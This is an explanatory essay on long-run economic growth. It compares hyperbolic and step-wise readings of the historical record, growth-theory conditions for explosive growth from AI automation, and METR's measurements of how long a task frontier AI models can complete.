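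Even with Kremer's own figure, B is only 0.2, so his estimates near 1 must depend heavily on the extremely slow growth before 10,000 BCE and the fast growth after 1500. Garfinkel's regressions support this. When he started in 10,000 BCE and added one observation at a time, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the record, but mainly because of a single observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Kremer had found that population already predicted growth by 4000 BCE, but his sample began a million years ago.

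Fitting a model to the whole record doesn't help much in choosing between the two readings. Garfinkel imagined an economy that didn't grow before 1700 and grew at a steady 2% afterward. Its growth rate jumps once and never accelerates gradually, but a regression of growth on size still gives a B above zero, because the economy was smaller before it started growing than after.

Archaeologists can roughly estimate past populations without relying on the atlas. They count dated remains from each period, such as bones and charcoal, and correct for the loss of older material. Garfinkel looked at published curves of these estimates for several regions. Most show a large, concentrated surge, often followed by flat or falling population, and archaeologists often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming in the region.

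The radiocarbon curves look more like jumps than a smooth hyperbola, but the evidence is weak. Garfinkel read the curves and their summary statistics without running a formal analysis of his own. Christiano doubted that radiocarbon counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also pointed out that the surges came at different times in different places, and that a continuous process with large random shocks can produce surges. Archaeologists may also date the start of "intensive" farming partly by the surge it is supposed to explain. Garfinkel put the chance that the curves are almost useless for this question at about one in three.

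### Parameters, priors and causal histories

With data this poor, the argument in the thread moved to priors. Christiano thought continuous acceleration deserved a higher prior. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, and a forecaster has to be uncertain about each of them. If a jump could fall in any of ten equally plausible periods, each version of the model gets only a tenth of the prior probability given to the model as a whole. The best version may fit history closely, but a comparison with a simpler model should also take its low prior into account.

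Hanson's results show that a simple penalty for parameters doesn't settle the question. His best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%, against 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials. With independent errors, that improvement over 54 observations would raise the log-likelihood by roughly 90, while BIC requires only about 10 to justify five extra parameters. But Hanson reported that his curve misses in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors are not independent and the 54 observations contain much less information than their number suggests. His hyperbola also did not allow for shocks that carry over. Christiano wanted to compare the exponentials with Roodman's version, which allows for them, and expected Roodman's to win on the population record for China, the series he trusted most. Neither he nor Garfinkel reported scores for such a comparison.

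Another commenter was only mildly persuaded by counting parameters. He argued that we know a good deal about how economies and technologies develop, and that this knowledge should easily outweigh a modest difference in complexity. He could think of concrete events that would have caused particular jumps, whereas the stories he knew for continuous growth relied on vague quantities like "knowledge" and "capital". He added that many industries, in his experience, improve quickly and then level off. Christiano replied that productivity usually improves fairly steadily for decades, and a third participant cited the cost records collected by Nagy, Farmer and their colleagues. The commenter who had described this levelling off thought the same records looked S-shaped, though he had judged them only by eye.

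Garfinkel was sympathetic to the idea of separate jumps because of economic history. Foragers could not accumulate much property because they kept moving. Farmers could, but their economies ran on plants, animals, wind and water, and organised research played almost no part in growth. Fossil fuels, science, education and modern finance removed several of these limits within a few centuries. Christiano found the change from foraging to farming a plausible jump, since farmed food can overtake foraged food. He found the list of industrial-era changes less convincing, because seven separate things that each raise growth would produce a gradual acceleration unless something made them all change together.

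The economic historian Robert Allen provides one such link. In Garfinkel's summary, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so employers had a reason to save labour, and cheap coal made it possible. The new industries made research profitable, and research then kept growth going. The changes were connected, so they arrived close together. But Allen's sequence begins with a trade boom that had already sped up growth, and Christiano thought this earlier acceleration was most of what a forecaster would want to predict.

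Geography is a stronger argument for a break. Britain and its neighbours produced most of the inventions behind the Industrial Revolution, while China, with something like 30 times as many people as Britain, made little technical progress in the same period. This would be surprising if population were the main cause. Kremer's theory can partly account for it, because inventions spread between countries and only the total number of inventors matters over long periods. Christiano would also attribute Britain's lead to chance. Random shocks in models like Roodman's can shift events by about 500 years, so China could have industrialised a few centuries later without contradicting the model. That reply is consistent, but it weakens the theory, because a model that tolerates errors of 500 years explains almost nothing about why growth took off in 1800.

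The data after 1500 are better, and Christiano considered them the clearest evidence for continuous acceleration, because growth rose over several centuries and three plain exponentials fit that rise very badly. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a real transition to look like a sum of exponentials, especially if it spread from country to country. Potatoes and maize from the Americas had also enlarged the food supply of Europe and Asia, a piece of luck that no growth law would predict.

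Apart from hyperbolic growth, Garfinkel found it most likely that growth was irregular within each era and stayed below a rough ceiling that later changes lifted. This account is less tidy than Hanson's model, and it avoids Christiano's objection to three precise exponentials. But because it allows nearly any path within each era, it assigns only a small probability to the path that history took, so it gains little support when the data are compatible with it. It also doesn't give forecasters a growth rate or a date for the next change.

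### Roodman's objections

Roodman, who joined the discussion, thought that both sides were comparing fits without defining a good fit. If a researcher assumes only that population equals some function of time plus an error, the function could be a hyperbola, an S-curve or any other shape, because the error can account for any gap between the curve and the data. To compare the candidates, the researcher also has to specify how the errors behave. If they are assumed to be independent but stay positive for a century, the curve has the wrong shape, however close it is to the data.

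He said Kremer was the only earlier author he had found who did this properly, and he thought Garfinkel had ignored it when imagining an economy with a single jump. Kremer's checks are less reassuring than this suggests. The Durbin-Watson statistic, a standard measure of whether one error predicts the next, is close to 2 when errors are independent and lower when errors of the same sign come in runs. Kremer obtained 1.10 and 0.84 for his main regressions on the full sample. His is the best statistical case for one continuous process, but the statistic rose to 1.73 only when he divided history into periods, with breaks in 200 BCE and 1970.

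Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth too narrowly, as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). A singularity requires only that B be above zero, so evidence against B = 1 counts against Kremer's particular estimate but leaves open whether economic history points toward a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

For population up to 1700, Garfinkel's confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1, includes 0, which would mean exponential growth, and ends close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output. The pre-industrial data are therefore evidence against a strong scale effect, but are consistent with either a weak one or none. Garfinkel used ordinary errors, whereas Roodman's model has shocks that carry over from one period to the next. Garfinkel also gave the regressions little weight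 in either direction because the data were so bad.

Roodman's own hindcasts had convinced him that growth may well have accelerated in episodes rather than along a smooth hyperbola, and his favourite part of Garfinkel's review was the radiocarbon evidence for local surges. But he still wanted a theory in which the present state of the economy produces the next episode. Hanson's sum of exponentials, taken literally, requires every later mode to have existed from the start, growing unnoticed. Before about 1300, an industrial economy that doubled every 15 years and became dominant in 1903 would have produced less than a dollar of output a year.

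### Whether growth would speed up again

If growth accelerates continuously, the growth rate should rise again as the economy expands, unless something has weakened the link between size and growth. The rise would begin gradually, and its timing would depend on the present growth rate. If growth comes in separate jumps, as Hanson suggests, there might be almost no warning. In his illustration, a new mode raises the growth rate by 6% in 2041 (for example, from 4% a year to 4.24%), and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

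Hanson's model does not avoid the singularity either, as Roodman pointed out. He reasoned that if the next mode doubles output every two weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. In the CES version of Hanson's model, output doubled about nine times under hunting before growth became 240 times faster, and almost eight times under farming before growth became about 150 times faster. If each later mode also lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the one before, the first would last about five months and the next about a day, so infinitely many modes would fit into little more than five months.

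The jumps in Hanson's model follow a hyperbola. Dividing the number of times the growth rate doubled by the number of times output doubled gives a scale effect of 0.89 (7.9 ÷ 8.9) for hunting to farming and 0.95 (7.2 ÷ 7.6) for farming to industry. For the sum of four exponentials, the same calculation gives between 0.5 and 0.9. The models disagree about what happens within each era, but extending the pattern of jumps assumes a scale effect of about the size that Kremer and Roodman estimated. Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

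Someone can believe in jumps without believing that they follow a pattern. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but finds no strong reason to expect new modes to arrive on a regular schedule. Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations have already happened. One commenter suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions and that we have already made most of them, in which case the last two centuries were the steep part of an S-curve.

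Garfinkel thought that even if growth accelerated in separate jumps, the outside view still favours another one. Growth has jumped twice, and he put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though lower than the hyperbolic model implies. His estimate has no time limit, and the two jumps were thousands of years apart, so the chance of another this century could still be small.

How much the recent slowdown should lower these odds depends on whether one counts opportunities for growth to accelerate by years or by doublings of output. If they come at a constant rate per year, six decades without acceleration are a tiny part of a ten-thousand-year record. Christiano preferred to count doublings, which gives the last few centuries much more weight and makes the noisy ancient data matter less. It also makes the slowdown stronger evidence against his view, because output has doubled about three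 times since 1960 without any lasting rise in growth. He agreed that decades of stagnation had made further stagnation more likely. He thought the historical record supported only "maybe, maybe not" about an acceleration soon, which is enough to reject the assumption that the future must resemble the recent past. For a more definite forecast, he looked at what was happening in technology.

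## When growth theory breaks the tie

When several curves fit the growth record about equally well, economists can ask what would have to happen in the economy for each curve to continue. Demographers could test the 1960 population equation this way because they could observe births and deaths separately. For world output, the corresponding causes are investment, research and the number of people available to work. Growth models differ mainly in which of these they explain and which they take as given.

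### Where growth comes from in the models

Exogenous growth models take technological progress as given. In the standard version, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, capital, labour and technology produce output, and part of the output is invested in more capital. Each additional machine adds less output than the last because the same workers have more machines to run. In the long run, output per person therefore grows only as fast as technology improves, and the modeller chooses that rate. Davidson found that most papers projecting world output to 2100 use models of this type, including those behind climate forecasts. The steady growth in their projections follows from the assumption of steady technological progress, so the models add no evidence for the trend beyond what the past data already provide.

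Fully endogenous models are meant to explain technological progress and sustain growth without a growing workforce. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, researchers produce ideas, and doubling the stock of ideas exactly doubles each researcher's productivity. In an earlier model by Marvin Frankel, a worker's productivity is exactly proportional to capital per worker. If either relation is slightly stronger than proportional, growth eventually explodes, and if it is slightly weaker, growth fades. Solow dismissed the idea that we could be lucky enough for the relation to be exactly proportional.

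In semi-endogenous models, introduced by Charles Jones in 1995, researchers also produce ideas, but each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, so growth can stay steady only if the amount of research keeps increasing.

### The difficulty of finding ideas

One equation covers both kinds of research model. Write A for the level of technology and S for research effort:

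dA/dt = c·S·A^φ

The constant c sets the scale. The exponent φ combines two opposing effects. Existing technology helps researchers, as the internet does, which raises φ. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. (Some versions also raise S to a power below 1, because researchers get in each other's way.) Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = c·S·A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

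The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If research effort grows at a rate n, the growth rate g itself changes at the rate

(dg/dt)/g = n − β·g

Growth is steady when the right-hand side is zero, which means that

g = n/β

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β is 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. Each doubling of technology takes nearly nine times (2^3.1) as much research as the one before. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4%/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, and because capital receives about 30% of income, output per person grows by 1.3%/0.7, or a little over 1.8% a year. This is very close to the American average since 1870, but it does not confirm the model, because Bloom and colleagues estimated β from much of the same growth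 record.

The growth rate g follows a logistic curve, as a population would, with n/β as its limit. If growth starts somewhat above or below 1.3%, about half the gap closes in 17 years. Semi-endogenous models can therefore explain why growth returns to a steady rate after a depression or a boom, as long as research effort keeps increasing at 4% a year.

If research effort stops growing, n is zero and the equation becomes dg/dt = −β·g². This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with the sign reversed, so 1/g rises by 3.1 every year instead of falling. A growth rate of 1.3% would halve in 25 years and drop to about 0.3% after 80.

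Romer's model corresponds to φ = 1, and therefore β = 0. Small departures from φ = 1 would hardly matter over a century, although critics usually object that nothing guarantees exactly this value. With constant research effort, growth that starts at 2% would be 1.7% after 80 years if φ were 0.9, and 2.4% if φ were 1.1. Even with φ at 1.1, the explosion would take 500 years. The record of research effort is stronger evidence against the model. If β = 0, 4% annual growth in effort doubles the growth rate every 17 years and multiplies it by about 25 in 80 years. But as Davidson points out, the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while growth in income per person has stayed roughly constant.

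Some later models avoid this problem by spreading researchers over more and more products, so that the number working on each one doesn't rise. Most of them require the number of products to grow in exact proportion to population. Pietro Peretto's 2020 model uses market incentives instead. Entrepreneurs start new firms whenever it is profitable, which dilutes research just enough to keep growth steady. Davidson finds this attempt impressive but doubts that it succeeds. The model predicts that the number of firms will grow faster than the population, and it implies that output would explode if a government banned new firms.

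### When more output means more research

In the models so far, the modeller chooses how fast research effort grows. Suppose instead that more output can support more of the people or machines that do research. In a poor farming society, more food can keep more children alive, and some of them will have new ideas. With sufficiently capable AI, a company could build more machines to do its research.

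Whether growth then accelerates depends on β and on how much production relies on things that output cannot expand. Let f be the share of production that depends on these fixed inputs, such as land, and let X stand for all the inputs that output can expand. Output is then A·X^(1−f), and people reinvest a constant share of it in more X. A 1% improvement in technology eventually allows X to grow by an additional 1/f per cent. If research effort rises in proportion to X, this leads in turn to a further technological improvement of 1/(β·f) per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if this second improvement is larger than the first, which means that

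β·f < 1

| Inputs that output cannot expand | f | Growth accelerates if β is below | Result with β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | any value | accelerates |
| Natural resources, with a 10% share | 0.1 | 10 | accelerates |
| Land, with a 30% share | 0.3 | 3.3 | accelerates, but only just |
| Human labour, with a 70% share | 0.7 | 1.4 | does not accelerate |
| Human labour, which does all production | 1 | 1 | does not accelerate |

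The last two rows describe economies that can buy more research but not more workers to make ordinary goods. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017) analysed the case in the last row, where machines do all the research. Even then, growth slows if φ is below zero. Roodman analysed an economy where natural resources have a 10% share and found the same limit as the table, which he expresses as φ above −9.

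The condition explains how growth can accelerate while ideas become harder to find. A β of 3.1 means each researcher contributes less and less, but if output can keep paying for enough additional researchers, their growing number more than offsets the decline. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The acceleration condition makes more precise Davidson's argument that falling birth rates broke the loop from output to people to ideas around 1880. In the table, the economy moved from the rows for land and natural resources to the row in which human labour is fixed. The number of researchers kept growing for other reasons, so growth settled at a roughly constant rate instead of fading.

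The timing fits the richest countries better than the world as a whole. World population growth kept speeding up until the 1960s, long after birth rates had begun to fall in Europe and North America. But if most researchers lived in the richer countries, falling birth rates there would have affected research first. Davidson found acceleration in output and income data for the United States, England and France when the data start in 1700 or 1800, but very little when they start around 1900. Growth in these countries has not accelerated for about 120 years, during which output grew 10- to 15-fold. World growth stopped accelerating only about 50 years ago, and world output has grown fivefold since then.

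A competing explanation is that acceleration stopped because ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century. Davidson tested this with several growth models. If additional output had continued to produce additional people, growth would have kept accelerating even if ideas were as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate. Once that link broke, acceleration would have ended even if ideas had been much easier to find. The table supports this, since any β above 1.4 prevents acceleration when human labour is fixed at a 70% share. The conclusion is less certain for farming economies. If land had a 30% share, a β of 3.1 is only slightly below the level that prevents acceleration, so somewhat harder research would have ended it without any change in birth rates.

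Two models of very long-run growth, by Jones (2001) and by Oded Galor and David Weil (2000), build in this change. In Jones's model, people have fewer children once they become rich enough. In Galor and Weil's, faster technological progress makes education more valuable, so parents choose fewer, better-educated children. Both models produce accelerating growth followed by steady growth. But Jones, Galor and Weil designed their models to reproduce that history, so the match is weak evidence that the models are right. As Davidson says, their complexity is also a reason not to trust them too much. The independently observed fall in birth rates is better evidence, because it is a step in the proposed mechanism and the population record shows it directly.

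If this explanation is right, explosive growth would not return unless output could again be used to produce more researchers and workers. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job more cheaply than a person. Society could then invest in more labour just as it invests in more factories. Artificial wombs or computer emulations of human brains might have the same effect. Without such a change, his preferred models predict slower growth, because the United Nations expects population growth to decline. One projection he cites, by Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017), is that income per person will grow by an average of only 0.45% a year until 2100.

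Extending Roodman's fitted curve gives an explosion date that depends on the level of output. A forecaster who accepts Davidson's argument instead needs to find out whether machines can replace human workers and researchers, and how soon. Output could double several times without bringing an explosion closer if machines still can't replace them, or growth could accelerate well before the fitted curve's date if they can.

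Economists can also look for the mechanism before it affects total growth. William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether computing was moving the American economy toward explosive growth, using productivity, wages, the price and quantity of capital, and capital's share of income. Five tests found no sign of this, and two found a trend so slow that extending it would put explosive growth around 2100. The data end in 2014, before most of the progress in modern AI, and they cover broad sectors, where a small new industry would be hard to detect. Davidson took the results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but gave them little weight for the second half of the century. Measurements inside AI laboratories could give earlier evidence of machines replacing researchers.

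### American growth and the slowdown in population

Roodman's objection that modellers assume steady growth also applies to semi-endogenous models. When output feeds back into every input, his equations almost never settle at a constant positive growth rate. Solow and Swan get constant growth by assuming that technology grows at a constant rate, and semi-endogenous models usually assume the same of population. Jones defends this assumption on the biological grounds that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Roodman calls this sensible but notes that population has not grown at a constant rate.

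In the United States, annual population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If research effort had grown only as fast as the American population, the steady growth rate of technology would have dropped from 0.9% to 0.2%. Instead, income per person kept growing by about 1.7% a year on average. Roodman concludes that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be a temporary break from acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

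However, the American population is a poor measure of the research behind American growth. Countries use one another's ideas, and as Jones wrote in 1997, Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. More countries, including Japan, have reached the technological frontier, and their researchers contribute to American growth too.

Jones's main answer is that research effort grew much faster than population. In a 2014 study that Davidson cites, Jones and John Fernald attributed 58% of American growth since 1950 to the rising share of people working in research and another 20% to better education, leaving about a fifth for population growth and everything else. If incomes had been growing by 2% a year, these three sources would have contributed about 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. Once the research share and education levelled off, growth would eventually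 fall toward 0.4%, close to Kruse-Andersen's projection.

This answer largely reconciles the theory with growth since 1950, but it makes the steadiness harder to explain. The research share and education had to rise at about the right speed to offset slower population growth, and nothing in the theory requires them to. The accounting also depends on the theory it is meant to defend, because converting a higher research share into a percentage of growth requires a model of how researchers produce ideas. Other studies explain overlapping parts of the same growth. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues credited 20% to 40% of the growth in output per person over about 60 years to better use of talent, for example as professions opened to women and to Black Americans. Adding 40% to Fernald and Jones's two figures would account for 118% of growth.

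Davidson accepts that so many offsetting changes make the theories hard to test. He regards steady income growth alongside slower population growth as only weak evidence against semi-endogenous models, and he assigns about a 75% probability to their explanation of the recent past. But the evidence for these models is also weaker because they could have been reconciled with somewhat faster or slower growth over the century.

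The models also cannot be used to date the slowdown. The research share cannot exceed 100%, but if it started at 1% and grew by 3% a year, it would take about 150 years to reach that limit. Practical limits would apply much sooner, but the growth equations do not specify them. Davidson still gives per-person growth of about 2% a 20% to 25% chance of lasting until 2100, because there may be a stabilising mechanism that economists have not identified.

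### A theory with fitted parameters

Growth theory gives forecasters a reason to prefer some curves, but researchers also estimate its parameters from historical data, and the estimates depend on measurement choices. To calculate research effort, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a wage index for highly skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research in Roodman's model uses output in general instead of labour, so he repeated the calculation with consumer prices. This moved the estimate of φ from −2.1 to −3.0 and that of β from 3.1 to 4.0.

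The change is large because, when growth is steady, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. In the example with technology growing at 1.3%, a β of 3.1 corresponds to research effort growing by 4% a year and a β of 4.0 to about 5.2%. Both describe the same past growth in technology. But with land at a 30% share, β·f rises from 0.93 to 1.2, and the model switches from accelerating growth to growth that fades. If AI systems did the research, the relevant price would be the cost of running them, rather than either price index.

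Estimates for different periods and technologies vary even more.

| What researchers measured | φ | β | Technology growth if research effort grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015, adjusted for skilled wages | −2.1 | 3.1 | 1.3% |
| US economy, 1930–2015, adjusted for consumer prices | −3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0% |
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Computer hardware performance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
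| Machine-learning software performance | 0.85 | 0.15 | 27% |

Roodman derived the figure for world output from a scale effect of B = 0.55, using the approximation φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B). He takes it as a sign that ideas have not clearly become harder to find over the very long run, even if they have in recent decades. But the approximation assumes that output feeds back into every input, an assumption Davidson rejects for the period since 1880. The estimate is also sensitive to the data. With yearly figures after 1950, B is 0.43 and φ is about −0.3.

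The hardware and software figures, from Bloom and colleagues and from Tamay Besiroglu (2020), describe the performance of particular technologies, so a 20% improvement in chips doesn't mean 20% growth in the economy. Davidson uses them to argue that the economy-wide β may be the wrong one for judging AI. If chips and software remain comparatively easy to improve, the number of AI researchers could grow faster and faster, which might speed up progress elsewhere even though research is harder on average. The argument depends on another extrapolation, that research on chips and software will stay as productive as it was in the years behind those estimates.

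### What could stop an explosion

Economists who doubt an AI explosion mostly accept that full automation would have dramatic effects in these models, but they question whether automation would ever be full enough. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, every task is essential, so growth depends on the tasks that are hard to improve. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, production can go no faster than that person. Something similar happened in farming. Productivity rose enormously, but once people had enough to eat, agriculture shrank to a small part of the economy, so further improvements hardly affect total growth.

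The objection rules out permanently accelerating growth, but a temporary explosion could still be very large. Suppose machines take over tasks that used to occupy 80% of working time, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which get no faster. Output can then rise fivefold at most, which would take about six years at 30% a year. If machines took over 99% of working time, output could rise a hundredfold, enough for 17 or 18 years of growth at that rate. The size of the explosion therefore depends heavily on how much work machines can't do, and the growth rate also depends on how quickly they take over the rest. If the same fivefold rise took 50 years, it would add only about 3.3% a year to growth.

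Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them, as with carers, priests and athletes. Davidson replies that a single group without this preference could grow explosively and dominate world output. He also doubts that competing powers would let their spending on automated tasks, such as weapons production, shrink to almost nothing. Both arguments about incentives are reasonable, but they depend on at least one large group being willing and able to automate everything else.

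Full automation would still not guarantee growth of 30% a year. If capital does all the work, output is A·K, where K is capital and A is now the output each unit of capital produces in a year. Capital then grows at the rate

s·A − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the rate at which capital wears out. With the 25% investment rate and 3% depreciation that Roodman uses as an illustration, growth of 30% requires A to be 1.32. Machines would have to produce output equal to their own cost in about nine months. If capital costs three years' output, growth is only about 5%. Explosive growth therefore needs capital that is about four times as productive, or a much higher investment rate, in addition to machines that can do every job. This model also shows that an explosion need not involve a singularity, because growth can rise as A improves without ever becoming infinite.

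Other possible limits include regulation, the supply of materials and the time physical experiments take. Davidson answers that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, and that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, so 30% would be only about three times as fast. But China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so its growth is little evidence of how quickly an economy could invent and install new technology. Davidson puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at under 50%, but acknowledges that he spent very little time on the question.

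### Davidson's odds and the economists' forecasts

In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it would then cause explosive growth (more than one in three). The 10% figure is a lower bound, and his own estimate, given in an appendix, was about 30%. He considered stagnation highly plausible if such AI did not arrive.

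The economists in the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find were far more confident that growth would stay near its recent rate. On average, they forecast 2.1% annual growth in world output per person until 2100, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average below 5%. The survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and included no questions about AI or explosive growth. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers therefore show what economists expect from the 20th-century record, but are weak evidence of how they would judge Davidson's mechanism.

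The two factors in Davidson's calculation depend on different evidence. The first is the chance that human-level AI arrives. The forecasts available to him ranged from 15% to 70% by 2080, and progress since 2021 is a reason to revise them. Growth theory has almost no bearing on that factor, but it matters for the second, the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. Someone who became certain that the technology would arrive by 2100 would raise his lower bound from 10% to about 33%. To raise it much further, they would also need evidence that the remaining bottlenecks were small.

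## AI task lengths: exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off?

Growth theory has little bearing on whether human-level AI will arrive, so forecasters turn to records of how fast AI models are improving. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, keeps the best known of these. It measures each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. When the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, they lie close to a straight line, which means roughly exponential growth. Researchers disagree about whether the line is bending, and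 in which direction.

### From test results to a trend line

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Making a financial simulation run 30 times faster, one of the longest tasks, is rated at eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored as a pass or a fail.

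For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). In METR's results, the 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, an AI model with a two-hour horizon would pass about 88% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. This logistic curve describes one AI model's success on tasks of different lengths and is unrelated to whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

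METR next plots the logarithm of the horizon h against release date for AI models that were at the frontier when released, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Each horizon is uncertain, but the errors are largely shared, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every AI model's score. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon.

The choice of whom to time also matters less for the slope. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. Multiplying every task length by the same factor would raise every horizon without changing the doubling time, but the doubling time does change if the factor differs between short and long tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the doubling time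 was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easy public problems were too low, which made the weaker AI models look worse than they were.

### Why the doubling time is 207, 131 or 89 days

The first version of the 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 212 days, and the current version gives 207. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) repeats the earlier figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the tasks and on the release date of the earliest AI model in the fit.

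| Tasks | AI models released since | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170, in the 2025 paper | 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Original 170, with later AI models | 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| Original 170 | 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| **New 228** | 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Original 170 | 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
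| **New 228** | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks steepened the line because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. It could not retest the AI models from before 2023, so it joined their old results to the new ones, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

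The start date changes the estimated doubling time even more. If growth had been exponential throughout, a later start would make the estimate less precise but would not consistently shorten it. Kwa and colleagues had already found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but they had little confidence in a separate 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

The shortening could mean that growth is superexponential, or that it switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one around late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Kremer's continuous acceleration and Hanson's separate jumps differ in a similar way. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement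 learning, the trial-and-error training behind the reasoning models, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Until then, companies can increase that kind of training much faster than their total budgets.

Even short forecasts depend on which doubling time is used. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, or 26 months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, 16 months if it doubles every 131 days, and 11 months if it doubles every 89 days.

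### How firm the newest figures are

METR's January table gives these horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| AI model | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | – |
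| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 still runs from under three hours to just over twelve. Shortly before those tasks came out, Thomas Kwa wrote in a METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026) that he had no idea whether the true value behind the earlier estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

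In an analysis for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry examined how much such figures depend on the method. The work followed the discovery that METR's software had mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong AI model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty raised the model's horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

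Few tasks are hard enough to show where the newest AI models begin to fail. None is rated at more than 30 hours, so the right-hand side of the curve depends heavily on results for easier tasks. Barry demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks.

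Fitting other reasonable curves changed the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. The curve that best predicted held-out groups of tasks used a single slope for all AI models and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the original estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry considered the scores legitimate. He took the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

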